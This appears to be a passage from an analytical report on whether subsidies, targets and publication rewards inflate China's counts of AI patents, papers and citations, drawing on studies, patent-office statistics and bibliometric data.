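Regional data also suggest that private firms are better than the state sector at turning research into patents. In *The network advantage*, Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues (2026) used data on 26 Chinese provincial-level regions from 2006 to 2020 to test whether a region files more AI patents when its researchers write AI papers with colleagues in other regions that patent a lot. Regions with stronger AI research attract more partners anyway, so the study used the number of elite universities founded before 1966 to help separate the effect of the links from that of existing strength. The links increased AI patenting, but almost only where private firms did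 most of the high-tech research. However, the study measured patenting by the number of applications per person, so the extra patents could be good or bad.

### Chinese AI patents lean more on American ones

Fang and colleagues also measure how much each country's patents draw on the other's. For Chinese patents, the formula is

reliance on US patents = (citations to US patents ÷ number of US patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents)

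A value of 1 means that Chinese patents are as likely to cite an American patent as a Chinese one. Reliance has risen in both directions since about 2005, so the two countries' technologies have not separated. But reliance is lopsided in AI, where Chinese patents rely on American patents more than other Chinese patents do, and American patents rely on Chinese patents less than other American patents do. The imbalance is largest in fields based on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware.

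Worthless patents can distort this measure. Suppose Chinese inventors cite 400 of 1,000 American patents and 800 of 1,000 Chinese ones, once each. Their measured reliance on American patents is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. If applicants then add 1,000 Chinese patents that nobody cites, reliance rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.4, or 1, even though the citations have not changed. The same added patents would halve the measured reliance of American patents on Chinese ones.

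Comparing AI with other fields avoids most of this problem, because Fang and colleagues divide by the same total number of patents for both. Their finding that Chinese inventors draw more on American technology in AI than in other fields is therefore more reliable than any direct comparison of the two countries' reliance. This finding fits the view that much of the most influential AI work was American, which one would not infer from patent counts alone.

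### The largest owners

According to Fang and colleagues, the ten largest holders of AI patents granted in China are four private technology companies (Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba), the state-owned electricity company State Grid, and five universities. The ten largest holders at the US patent office are all companies, and five are foreign: Canon, Sony, Fujitsu and Toshiba from Japan, and Samsung from South Korea.

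The mix is similar in generative AI. The table combines figures from WIPO and from National Law Review's *WIPO Data Shows China’s Generative AI Patent Surge Outpacing the World* (2026).

| Owner | Type | Generative AI patent families, 2014–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Japanese telecommunications and investment group | 2,985 |
| Tencent | Chinese internet company | 2,702 |
| Ping An | Chinese insurance group | 2,240 |
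| Baidu | Chinese internet company | 1,902 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Chinese state research institution | 1,396 |
| State Grid | Chinese state-owned electricity company | 1,144 |
| Alphabet (Google) | American technology company | 1,083 |
| Zhejiang University | Chinese university | 903 |
| Microsoft | American technology company | 865 |
| IBM | American technology company | 821 |

Three quarters of State Grid's patent families date from 2024 and 2025. State Grid runs power lines across most of China and may well have uses for AI, but large state firms have also had patent targets, and a patent count does not distinguish between these reasons for filing. Ping An is a private insurer, but private companies can also have reasons to collect patents, such as the tax break for certified high-tech firms.

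AI patenting in China has also spread beyond the ten cities that led in the early 2000s. Other cities' share of new AI patents rose from 13 to 26 percent, while the comparable American share has stayed near 50 percent since 2010. Fang and colleagues see this as other cities catching up, in line with state efforts to spread research across the country. Local subsidies and competition between city officials could produce the same pattern without as much new research.

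### SoftBank and strategic filing

SoftBank became the largest owner through a filing drive in 2023, which appears to have been the company's own decision. WIPO does not mention a subsidy and connects the drive with SoftBank's wider shift toward AI, including its computing centers in Japan and its leading role in Stargate, an American data center project.

Companies may file many patents even without public money, for example to trade them in licensing negotiations or to discourage rivals from suing. In the inequality for when filing is worthwhile, these strategic motives raise V, the patent's value to its owner, while subsidies add f or g. Either can raise the patent count without more invention.

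Strategic and subsidized filings still differ as evidence. A strategic filer pays its own fees, so it must believe that the applications are worth more than they cost, even if only for bargaining, while a subsidized applicant may not. A filing drive by one company is also easy to find and remove from a country's total, as with Japan's. The effect of a subsidy is harder to remove because it is spread over thousands of applicants who would have filed some of their patents anyway. Many Chinese companies probably have both motives.

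Published applications are also a weak sign of what SoftBank has invented, because applicants in Japan must request examination separately. In 2023, Japan's patent office received 300,133 applications and 230,184 requests for examination, according to statistics from IP5, the group of the world's five largest patent offices. Many of those requests were for older applications, but the gap suggests that applicants never request examination for a sizable share of their filings. SoftBank's drive was enough to change Japan's rank in generative AI, though it made up only about 1 percent of that year's applications in Japan.

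### Leading model developers may hold few patents

In late 2025, OpenAI had 35 patent filings of any kind. State Grid and Alphabet each have more than 30 times as many patent families in generative AI alone, and because a family can contain several filings, the real gap may be larger. WIPO gives no figures for Anthropic or the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so these two and OpenAI can't be compared on the same date. Alphabet and Baidu also develop models, but they patent heavily, so developers clearly follow different patenting policies.

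WIPO thinks OpenAI prefers secrecy, which makes particular sense for training methods. A company that patented a training method would have to publish it, and could then hardly tell whether competitors were using it in their own data centers. A patent on a feature that users can see is easier to enforce. OpenAI's patents fit this reasoning, since they cover products such as image generation, code generation and text editing rather than the basic design of its models.

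## What changed when China withdrew the subsidies

Since 2020, Chinese authorities have been winding down the payments that encouraged people to file patents. Applications for invention patents kept growing, while applications for utility models were higher three years later and then fell sharply. This is rough evidence that most applicants were not filing for the money, because otherwise filings should have collapsed.

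### The end of the payments

The government started with universities, asking them in early 2020 to stop rewarding staff for filing patents and to phase out rewards for granted ones, according to its website, gov.cn. It also told them to ignore patent counts when hiring staff, appraising them and awarding professional titles.

The general withdrawal began on January 27, 2021, when the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), the national patent office, issued a notice to local governments. *国家知识产权局关于进一步严格规范专利申请行为的通知* (2021) gave them until the end of June to stop all payments at the filing stage. After that, they could support only invention patents that had already been granted, at home or abroad. The support could not exceed half of the official fees or cover renewal or attorney fees. Utility models therefore lost all aid at once. Grant rewards for invention patents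 were to end before 2025, and a second notice in January 2022 told local governments to cut them by at least 25 percentage points a year, as reported in Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022).

These rules removed most of the incentive, at least on paper. In the earlier illustration, the two payments together made it worth filing any application with an even chance of approval. Under the 2021 rules, there is no filing subsidy, and the grant reward is at most about 2,450 yuan, half of the roughly 4,900 yuan in official fees. For the same application to be worth filing, the patent must be worth at least 13,550 yuan to its owner, not much less than the 16,000 yuan needed without any support.

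CNIPA also barred local governments from setting binding targets for the number of applications, assigning quotas to companies or patent agencies, or competing with each other over application numbers, including PCT applications. But it planned to publish each region's shares of "high-quality" and irregular applications, so superiors could still compare officials on these figures. A region whose figures worsened for a whole year could lose honorary titles and preferential treatment.

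Some local governments seem to have missed the deadlines. At a press conference on January 23, 2026, CNIPA's deputy head, Rui Wenbiao, said the office was still promoting the "complete elimination" of local subsidies for both applications and grants. That was four and a half years after the filing subsidies should have ended. It is unclear how many places still pay, or how much. Rui also cited a rule from nine government departments that patent counts should not directly serve as the main criterion for evaluating people, institutions or companies, according to *CNIPA January 2026 Press Conference* (2026), a post on patent attorney Aaron Wininger's blog, China IP Law Update. The rule is weaker than the government's 2020 instructions to universities because it still allows patent counts as a secondary criterion.

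### Irregular applications

CNIPA uses the term "irregular" (or "abnormal") for applications that don't reflect real invention, and for related misconduct. The official definition, which appears in China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Releases Report on the Development of Building a Strong Intellectual Property* (2025), covers nearly identical applications, fabricated data, plagiarism, inventions clearly beyond the applicant's research capacity, and inventions that software has generated mostly at random. It also covers scattering related applications across names or addresses to avoid detection, and trading in patents that nobody means to use. Limiting an invention's scope unnecessarily is also irregular, which would include claiming a lamp only when it has a brass base.

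CNIPA identified 815,000 irregular applications in 2021 and investigated 597,000 in 2024. Wininger calculates that the 2024 number was about 10.2 percent of all applications that year, assuming it includes utility models and designs. The share was higher in 2021. *Transnational Ramifications of Elevating the Inventiveness Threshold for Chinese Utility Model Patents* (Yu, 2026) reports that China received 1.59 million applications for invention patents and 2.85 million for utility models that year. The 815,000 irregular applications equal 18 percent of that total, and somewhat less once designs are included.

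This doesn't show that gaming fell by a quarter, because the number depends on how hard the office looks for it, and the office had announced a year-long campaign for 2021. Applicants may also have learned to avoid detection.

A tenth also doesn't measure how much incentives inflate the count, because filing a real but trivial improvement to collect a reward isn't irregular. The 2021 notice ordered officials to deduct irregular applications from the filing statistics. If they did this consistently, the published totals already exclude the irregular applications they caught, and an analyst who subtracted another tenth would remove them twice.

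### Filings and grants in 2025

The table combines application figures from China IP Law Update's *China 2025 Patent Filing Trends* with grant figures from *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (Wininger, 2026), which uses the patent office's data.

| China | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention patent applications | 1.83 million | 1.93 million | +5.4% |
| Utility model applications | 3.18 million | 2.65 million | −16.8% |
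| Invention patents granted | 1.04 million | 0.97 million | −7.0% |
| Utility models granted | 2.01 million | 1.46 million | −27.3% |
| Designs granted | 0.64 million | 0.67 million | +3.6% |
| All grants | 3.70 million | 3.10 million | −16.2% |

Total Chinese patent grants fell 16 percent, and utility models account for more than 90 percent of that drop. AI rankings usually count invention patents, so the fall in total grants is weak evidence of a change in the counts they use.

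The 7 percent fall in invention grants may mean little too. Grants in the first half of 2025 were down 28.75 percent on a year earlier, according to Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *Chinese Invention Patent Grants Down Almost 29% in First Half of 2025* (2025). Together with the full-year figures, this implies that grants in the second half were up about 18 percent on a year earlier. The swing more likely reflects how fast examiners processed applications, most of them filed in 2023 and 2024, than changes in how much China was inventing.

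Applications are a better measure of how applicants responded. Utility models lost all official aid in mid-2021, yet applicants filed 12 percent more of them in 2024 than in 2021. Applications did not fall sharply until 2025, when they dropped to 7 percent below their 2021 level. Either the subsidies had not been the main reason for filing utility models, or many local governments kept paying them.

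### How large an effect the growth could hide

Applications for invention patents from within China rose from 1,344,817 in 2020 to 1,774,890 in 2025, or by 32 percent. This does not mean that subsidies had no effect, because growth for other reasons could have outweighed the loss. If subsidies had raised the count by a share s and their effect had disappeared completely by 2025, filings without subsidies must have grown by a factor of

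1.32 × (1 + s)

For s = 0.3 this is 1.72, or about 11 percent a year for five years. The table shows the same calculation for the three estimates of the subsidies' effect discussed earlier.

| Subsidies had raised filings by | Fall if they ended and nothing else changed | Other growth needed per year, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (Dang and Motohashi) | 23% | 11% |
| 160% (Li, upper figure) | 62% | 28% |
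| 560% (Putnam and colleagues' whole gap) | 85% | 54% |

Chinese filings grew by 30 percent a year in the 2000s, so growth of 11 percent a year is easy to believe, but growth of 54 percent is not. The withdrawal is therefore good evidence against the view that subsidies alone were behind most Chinese applications for invention patents, but it can't be used to determine whether subsidies inflated the number of applications by 30 percent or not at all.

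Even the first conclusion holds only if the payments actually stopped and nothing replaced them. Putnam and colleagues' gap also includes the effects of promotions and tax breaks, many of which survived the reform, so their figure could still be a correct estimate of the combined effect of everything that inflated the count.

### The search for a causal estimate

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the withdrawal. Labarbe's study comes closest, comparing listed companies before and after the change, but it has no comparison group of unaffected companies. He sorted the 50 most active companies by how they responded and found nine patterns. Some companies that were moving into digital technology replaced one kind of patent with another, while a group of large industrial firms hardly changed. Digitalization did not explain how industrial companies responded more broadly.

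Labarbe's data cover only companies listed on the main boards in Shanghai and Shenzhen. They leave out universities, unlisted firms and companies on the STAR Market, the Shanghai board where many young technology companies list. Several of these groups are the applicants most likely to have depended on subsidies.

Some local governments were slow to comply, which could make a better study possible. If one city stopped paying in 2021 and a similar one in 2024, a researcher could compare their filings in the years between, much as Dang and Motohashi compared provinces that had started paying at different times. Cities that had paid generously should also show a larger drop than cities that had paid little. Until someone makes these comparisons, explanations of the national figures rest on timing and on differences between types of patent.

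### Why utility models fell and invention patents did not

Stricter examination is the most obvious explanation for the fall in utility models. Yu explains that since January 20, 2024, examiners have been able to reject a utility model that is "manifestly deficient in inventiveness". Before that, applicants could expect approval for almost anything in the right format. When approval is less likely, an invention must be worth more to justify an application. Stricter examination should therefore reduce filings and increase the share that examiners reject, and both happened in 2025.

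The rule can't explain the whole decline, because grants of utility models had already fallen by 25 percent in 2023, the year before it took effect. The campaign against irregular applications may have caused the earlier drop. There was a lot to cut, since owners were not using about 40 percent of granted utility models, according to a 2021 CNIPA survey that Yu cites.

Foreign applicants can serve as a small comparison group because they face the same examiners but mostly could not collect local subsidies. Their utility model applications fell 3.6 percent in 2025, compared with 16.8 percent for Chinese applicants. The difference suggests that domestic applicants had been filing weaker utility models, or had lost an incentive to file that most foreign applicants never had. But foreign applicants filed only 6,111 utility models in 2025, and they may already have been more selective.

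Some applicants probably switched from utility models to invention patents. Invention patents kept some official support until 2025, they count toward a new national target, and each one earns a company as much credit toward high-tech tax status as six utility models. In 2025 Chinese applicants filed about 535,000 fewer utility models and 103,000 more invention applications. If one in five of the missing utility models had become an invention application, that would account for the whole increase. Labarbe's companies moved in the same direction. But no source tracks individual inventions from one category to the other, so the extent of the switching is a guess.

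Incentives the reform left in place could also have kept filings up. Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China to Cancel All Patent Subsidies* (2021) lists the lower tax rate for certified high-tech companies, the patent requirements for listing on the STAR Market and, reportedly, shorter prison sentences. The tax rate alone is worth far more to a profitable company than the lost refunds, which may explain why the aggregate barely changed for Labarbe's listed companies and the smaller ones changed more.

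Real growth in research may also explain some of the added invention applications, and there is some independent evidence of such growth. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links patents to scientific papers that use the same technical phrases, and finds that Chinese researchers increasingly produce the new science behind China's own patents. On the main version of the measure, China's share of that science has passed the American share, although the United States was still ahead in 2025 on at least one other version. China's growing research base makes some growth in invention applications likely, but this evidence does not show that the added applications came from that research, because the method picks up the patents closest to science and provides little information about the rest.

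AI tools may have made applications cheaper to write. In the inequality for when filing pays, a tool that replaces a 3,000-yuan attorney has the same effect as a 3,000-yuan filing subsidy, because the tool lowers c by as much as the subsidy raises f. Some systems already draft patents automatically, and *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (2025) is part of a growing literature on generating and checking patent text with language models. But nobody has shown how many Chinese applications such tools produced. Cheaper drafting should also have increased the number of utility models, which are simpler to write, but that number fell. AI drafting therefore seems unlikely to be the main explanation so far.

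Some of the response may be delayed, which could help explain why invention applications have not fallen yet. 2025 was the first year in which local governments were supposed to pay for neither applications nor grants, and research begun under the old rules was still producing inventions. A delay is a less convincing explanation for utility models. They lost their official aid in 2021 but did not drop until inventiveness checks had arrived, so stricter examination fits the timing better than the end of subsidies does. Any local governments that kept paying would make the two effects harder to separate, however.

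### High-value invention patents

China kept setting patent targets, but its five-year plan for 2021–2025 replaced the target for all invention patents per 10,000 people with one for "high-value" invention patents. The figure was 14 per 10,000 people in 2024 and 16 at the end of 2025, above the target. By the end of June 2026 China had 2.36 million such patents, according to *China's high-value invention patents reach 2.36 million by end-June* (2026), or about 16.8 per 10,000 people. The goal for 2030 is more than 22.

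A granted invention patent counts as high-value if it meets any one of four criteria, which CNIPA explained at a July 2026 press conference covered by Yicai's *每万人口高价值发明专利拥有量”再次列入“十五五”主要指标* (2026). Some of these criteria are much easier to fake than others.

| Criterion | Cost of meeting it with a worthless invention |
|---|---|
| The patent is in a "strategic emerging industry" | Low: choose a favored subject |
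| The owner has a granted foreign patent on the same invention | High: foreign fees, attorneys and a second patent office |
| The owner has kept the patent in force for more than 10 years | High: a decade of rising renewal fees |
| The invention has won a national science and technology award or a China Patent Award | High: the applicant has to convince a jury |

Before the reform, Shanghai gave applicants 50,000 yuan for each foreign patent they obtained through the PCT, according to Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner, compared with 2,500 yuan for a Chinese one. Subsidies that large made a foreign patent weaker evidence of how much its owner valued the invention. New filings cannot count toward the current goal under the 10-year criterion, because no application filed after 2020 can meet it by the end of 2030. A local government could still pay owners to renew old patents, although the 2021 notice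 forbids this.

More than 70 percent of high-value patents are in strategic emerging industries, and CNIPA expects the share to rise. The remaining patents, just under 30 percent or about 5 per 10,000 people, must have met one of the three costly criteria. Many of the others may have met one too, but the announcements don't report how many qualify through their industry alone. The number of patents with some evidence of value beyond their subject could therefore be anywhere from about 5 to 16.8 per 10,000 people.

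The high-value label is almost useless for judging the quality of AI patents. People's Daily's *从16件到大于22件* (2026) lists AI first among the fields where the qualifying patents are concentrated. Many AI patents therefore count as high-value by subject alone, whether they cover an important training method or a fuzzy controller for a cooling fan. Counting only China's high-value AI patents would exclude utility models and lapsed patents, but probably not much else.

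### Better patents or more patents in favored fields

CNIPA argues that the target steers effort toward quality and toward industries that matter for the economy. The target is harder to game than one for applications, because an examiner has to grant the patent and the owner has to keep paying for it, or the patent lapses and drops out of the total.

The patent office also points to changes at universities, where worthless patents had seemed most likely. More than 1,200 universities and research institutes now assess inventions before filing, according to People's Daily. At Shandong University, staff ask whether an invention has commercial prospects and is worth patenting, even if the research is good. Such reviews could remove many of the applications that academics used to file to get promoted. But the number of institutions doing them doesn't show how many applications they turn down.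 A university that wants more high-value patents also has little reason to turn down an AI application that an examiner is likely to approve.

Companies held 77 percent of high-value patents at the end of 2025, and some can show earnings from them. The state-owned China State Shipbuilding Corporation told the newspaper that it had more than 1,000 inventions for ships that carry gas at low temperatures, and that the ships had added over 74 million yuan in profit. That is roughly 74,000 yuan per invention, far more than a patent costs, although the ships would have earned some of it without patents. The value of contracts for patented technology across China also rose 18.8 percent in 2025, to 1.18 trillion yuan, which suggests growing use of patents but doesn't show that the target caused it.

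Critics could reply that the target moves the inflation into favored fields. Chen and colleagues' work on the year-end rush suggests that city officials compete on whatever their superiors compare. If that is now high-value patents, the easiest way to get ahead is to encourage more patents labeled as AI, chips or new energy. This would explain the rising share of strategic industries, but so would companies doing more research in those industries, which the government supports in many other ways.

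The national goal puts little pressure on anyone. Getting from 16 to 22 by 2030 takes growth of about 6.6 percent a year, and the figure grew by about 14 percent in 2025. Even at the slower pace of early 2026, when it rose by 0.8 in half a year, it would reach 24 by 2030. Provinces and cities may add pressure by setting themselves harder goals, as they did with the old targets.

Comparing patents in strategic industries with those just outside them could test whether inflation has moved into AI. If applicants are gaming the target, patents in the favored fields should have become narrower since 2021 and drawn fewer citations from foreign patents, relative to patents in neighboring fields. None of the four criteria for high-value patents requires a patent to have earned any money. Shan Xiaoguang, an intellectual property professor at Tongji University, proposed a more direct standard in People's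 Daily, that high-value patents should bring considerable economic value.

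## Research papers and citations

Analysts who distrust patent counts often use research papers instead, but Chinese universities were paying for papers nearly a decade before Shanghai began paying patent fees. Around 1990, the physics department at Nanjing University began paying its researchers US$25 for each paper in the Web of Science, a commercial database of selected journals. Nanjing then published more such papers than any other Chinese university for seven years in a row, and other universities copied its policy.

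### Cash, careers and rankings

*Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) covers 168 reward policies that 100 Chinese universities issued between 1999 and 2016. Rewards for a single paper ranged from $30 to $165,000, and the largest was worth about 19 years of an average professor's salary. Most universities set the amount by the journal's impact factor, roughly the average number of recent citations per article. Of the 168 policies, 118 paid only the first author.

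| Journal | Average reward, 2008 | Average reward, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* or *Science* | $26,212 | $43,783 |
| *JASIST* (information science, top rank) | $1,737 | $2,488 |
| *Journal of Documentation* (second rank) | $1,082 | $1,408 |
| *PLOS ONE* (third rank) | $1,096 | $984 |

A reward for a published paper resembles a reward for a granted patent, because a reviewer has to approve the work first. But an author can keep sending a rejected paper to other journals, while a patent applicant has to convince one patent office.

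*China's Research Evaluation Reform* (Shu, Liu and Larivière, 2022) describes papers in the Science Citation Index, part of the Web of Science, as mandatory for doctoral degrees, hiring and promotion. Universities also needed these papers to rise in rankings and get into national funding programs, which may be why less prestigious universities paid more for them. In 2016 these universities paid an average of $1,661 for a *PLOS ONE* paper, compared with $401 at elite universities.

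Quan and his co-authors did not test whether the rewards increased output. The number of Chinese papers in the database grew about 18-fold between 1995 and 2013, but China's research spending grew 34-fold, so the growth in papers could have happened without the rewards.

Like China, Spain has rewarded volume. In 1994 it introduced an assessment system based on the number of publications, according to *Pandora's Box* (2024), and by 2021 it ranked 11th in the world for scientific output. Spanish academics complained that the system encouraged low-quality papers, and the government has since proposed assessing a broader range of work.

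### The 2020 restrictions

In February 2020, China's science and education ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for journal papers. Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020) reports that the ministries also barred institutions from hiring or promoting researchers based solely on their number of papers or citations. The immediate cause was public anger early in the COVID-19 pandemic that Chinese scientists had published evidence of human-to-human transmission in an international journal, where local health workers learned of it.

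The order had little visible effect at first. Chinese authors published a record 590,649 papers in the Web of Science in 2020, although many of these must have been under way before the order. Shu and his co-authors found that only 16 of 31 provincial governments wrote their own documents, none of which proposed an alternative to counting papers. Some universities replaced the cash with points that staff could convert into salary at the end of the year, which the order did not forbid. Others suspended performance awards for the year, according to *A study on the content of integrity policies and research integrity management*. The education ministry also kept using citation indicators to choose universities for its main funding program.

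Some institutions have since changed how they evaluate staff. China Daily (2026) reports that Tsinghua University now asks staff for up to five works that best represent them, so academics there have little to gain from publishing additional weak papers. The rule's effect on national output is unknown, and there seems to be no estimate of how many papers the 2020 restrictions prevented.

A newer policy could make China's paper count too low. The National Natural Science Foundation of China requires projects funded since 2025 to publish at least 20 percent of their representative papers in domestic journals. The AI Index counts only English-language publications, so it leaves out papers that researchers publish in Chinese-language journals instead, even if the research is the same.

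### Split papers, paper mills and retractions

The easiest way to inflate a paper count is to split one study into several papers. At the average rewards for 2016, an author earned $2,488 for one paper in *JASIST* but $2,816 for two in the lower-ranked *Journal of Documentation*. Splitting a study good enough for *Nature* or *Science* would have earned the author less, since one paper in either journal earned as much as 45 in *PLOS ONE*.

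One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal and collected more than half of the university's cash rewards between 2004 and 2009. The papers reported new crystal structures from the professor's laboratory, so they were not fraudulent, but they earned quick rewards that long-term research would not have. Quan and colleagues do not estimate how common such behavior was.

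Paper mills are businesses that sell mass-produced papers, often fabricated, to people who want to appear as authors. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) combined several expert-made lists into a set of 32,786 suspected paper-mill articles. The number of these articles was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for all scientific papers.

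The suspected articles are still a small part of the literature. The whole list equals less than 0.6 percent of the about 5.6 million articles that journals and conferences published in 2020 alone. Experts think most paper-mill articles remain undetected, but even if the list includes only one in ten, the true total would equal about 6 percent of a single year's output. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rapid growth may come from better detection.

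The closest figures for computer science cover conferences run by IEEE, an engineering association whose meetings cover computing and electronics. Richardson's team checked 19,969 of these conferences for "tortured phrases", the odd wording produced by software used to disguise copied text, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". They flagged 183 conferences, or about 0.9 percent, because abnormally many of their papers contained such phrases. At least seven conference series were flagged every year they were held, for three years or more. The figures do not separate AI from other subjects.

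Paper mills have customers in many countries. Researchers examined five journals in which one company, ARDA, had promised to place papers. Of the papers whose authors' country they could identify, 26 percent came from India, 19 percent from Iraq and 12 percent from Indonesia.

Shu and colleagues report that China had 24 percent of the world's retracted papers in 2020 and that its share of retractions has exceeded its share of publications since 2004. More recently, the publisher Hindawi retracted about 9,600 articles, and about 8,200 of them had at least one co-author with a Chinese affiliation, according to a report cited in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*. Those 8,200 retractions are equal to only about 1.4 percent of the papers that Chinese authors published in 2020.

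Subtracting retracted papers would hardly change a national count and would miss most of the bad ones. Publishers had retracted only 34 percent of 2,213 articles that critics had linked to one another through duplicated images. Retractions also depend on which publishers investigate, so a country can have more retractions because its researchers favor a publisher that has started checking.

Language models make fake and thin papers easier to write. Reese Richardson told The Debrief that science cannot deal with existing fraud and is not ready for what generative AI could do to the literature. The effect on national paper counts is hard to measure, because many researchers use a language model only to improve their English, and a paper written by AI can still report a real result.

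### National shares of AI papers and citations

Analysts usually correct for an inflated paper count by counting citations, or only the most-cited papers. The choice of measure makes a large difference in the latest figures from Stanford HAI's AI Index.

| AI research, 2024 | China | United States | China relative to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 times |
| Share of citations | 20.6% | 12.6% | 1.6 times |
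| Papers among the 100 most cited | 41 | 46 | 0.9 times |

Europe had 11.1 percent of the papers but 19.5 percent of the citations. India had 7.6 percent of the papers. These shares are rough because many papers have no known country.

China's lead shrinks with each step toward more selective counting, as one would expect if its total contained many weak papers. But American papers could also get more citations because their authors are better known. And the difference between 41 and 46 papers is small enough to be chance. The longer trend is clearer, with the American number down from 64 in 2021 and the Chinese one up from 33. (A paper with authors in both countries counts for both.)

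A country's paper count is easier to game than its total citations or its number of papers among the 100 most cited, since every thin paper adds one to the count. Total citations are only somewhat harder to game, because thin papers add citations to earlier papers, just as subsidized patents do to earlier patents. The number of papers in the top 100 is the hardest to game, because a thin paper has almost no chance of getting there. Thousands of thin papers could still help an already prominent paper from the same country reach the top 100 by citing it.

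### Home bias in citations

Researchers tend to cite colleagues from their own country, which inflates citation counts for countries that publish many papers. *Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) estimates how much stronger this tendency is than a country's size would explain. The study uses 3.75 million articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading English-language science journals, and about 202 million citations to those articles.

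They reason that if nationality did not matter, a country that writes 15 percent of the world's papers would supply 15 percent of the citations to every country's work, including its own. Home bias is the excess over that:

home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − its share of the world's papers

To correct a country's total, they reduce its home citations to the expected number and leave foreign citations unchanged. This simplifies to

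adjusted citations = total citations × (1 − home bias)

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citations from home | 57.2% | 37.1% |
| Expected share, given its number of papers | 14.9% | 21.2% |
| Home bias | 42.3 points | 15.9 points |
| Citations received, 2000–2021 | 16.9 million | 81 million |
| Adjusted citations | about 9.8 million | about 68 million |

China's home bias was the largest of any major country overall and in 18 of 20 fields. Iran and India followed at 23.2 points each. After adjusting for this bias, China fell from second to fourth place in total citations, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, and from 14th to 20th in citations per paper.

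A large research community naturally cites itself more, so the formula subtracts the country's share of papers. In China's case this correction is probably too small. Papers collect citations for years after publication, and China's share of articles in the leading journals rose from 1.1 to 25.8 percent over the period. A Chinese article from 2015 was therefore cited by later papers, more of which were Chinese than when it was published. Using 25.8 percent as the expected share would reduce China's home bias to about 31 points, which is still higher than India's or Iran's.

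Researchers in one country may also cite each other because they work on the same problems, in which case home bias would reflect specialization within the 20 broad fields rather than favoritism. Qiu and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. In countries with a strong home bias, home citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic. They suggest that some Chinese authors cite colleagues and senior figures who may later judge their grant proposals and promotions, but they did not test this.

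A more serious problem is that foreigners may cite Chinese work too little. The same three economists studied chemistry in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2022) and found that American researchers cited Chinese articles only half as often as articles from other countries. After controlling for quality, Qiu and colleagues still found a gap of 28 percent. Fewer foreign citations raise the home share even if nobody at home cites too much.

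The ranking is sensitive to how much foreign researchers undercite Chinese work. Suppose, as an extreme case, that they gave Chinese work in every field 28 percent fewer citations than it deserved. Adding the missing citations would raise China's adjusted total from 9.8 million to about 13 million. That would put China ahead of Germany, which had 12.2 million before any adjustment, and perhaps ahead of the United Kingdom, which had 13.8 million. China would still be far behind the United States.

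If the home bias in science as a whole also applied to AI, China's lead over the United States in AI citations would shrink from 64 to about 12 percent. The correction for AI could be quite different. Chinese authors wrote 42.5 percent of the articles in leading computer science journals in 2021, so one would expect many home citations there even without bias. The study also leaves out conference papers, which make up about a quarter of AI papers. Counting how often other countries cite a nation's best AI papers would avoid most home bias, but it would underrate China if foreigners overlook Chinese work.

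### Laboratories that publish less

Paper counts can also understate capability, because they miss discoveries that companies keep secret. The number of industry papers among the 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. Yet companies produced over 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training data volume of several of their largest systems.

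The fall to six papers may exaggerate the change. The AI Index separately counts papers that companies write with universities, so a shift toward joint work would also lower the industry figure. But secrecy is a plausible cause of the fall, as it is of OpenAI's small number of patents.

This affects the United States more than China. Companies account for about a quarter of American AI papers, compared with 18 percent of Chinese ones, and all three developers named above are American. When such a company stops publishing, the American paper count falls while American capability stays the same or grows.

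### Patents linked to papers

An analyst could try to avoid both kinds of inflation by checking whether a country's patents build on its own science. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* checks 6.4 million Chinese invention patents by matching their scientific phrases, such as "layered oxide structure", to earlier papers. Ziyu Chen and Christopher Esposito divided the credit for each phrase equally among the papers that contained it, then assigned each paper's share to its last author's country.

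In 2000, Chinese papers received 1 percent of the credit and American papers 32 percent. China passed the United States in 2021, and by 2025 the Chinese share was 26 percent and the American share 17 percent. Chinese papers also led American ones for AI patents by 2025. Chen and Esposito conclude that limiting China's access to American science would now do less to slow Chinese inventors.

However, a country's share of the credit depends on how many papers it publishes. Suppose a phrase appears in 100 papers, of which 20 are Chinese and 30 American. If rewards lead Chinese authors to write 50 more papers containing it, the Chinese share rises from 20 to 47 percent and the American share falls from 30 to 20 percent, even if the patents stay the same and no inventor reads the new papers. The timing fits this explanation, since the United States published the most papers in the journals studied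 until 2018, and China took the lead a few years later.

Chen and Esposito partly address the problem by limiting their main results to journals with an impact factor of at least 1. When they raise the minimum to 10, China still leads, by 27 to 22 percent, but the lead shrinks from 9 points to 5. The filter should remove most paper-mill products. It does less to correct for the effect of rewards in general, because universities paid the most for papers in high-impact journals, and home citations can raise a journal's impact factor.

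Worthless patents are a smaller concern. Among Chinese patents that applicants also filed in the United States, at extra cost, Chinese papers received 23 percent of the credit, again more than American papers. The pattern also held for each of 14 leading organizations. These include Huawei and the carmaker BYD, which have products to protect and less reason than a university to file patents to help staff get promoted.

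The strongest evidence for Chinese originality comes from phrases less than ten years old. Chinese authors were the first to use 46 percent of those in the 2025 patents, and American authors 12 percent. Among older phrases, which are much more common, Chinese authors were first to use 3 percent and American authors 41 percent. Publishing many papers makes it easier to be one of many users of a phrase than to be the first, but a country that publishes more papers will still introduce more phrases. The data on papers end in January 2024, so the newest AI terms are also missing.

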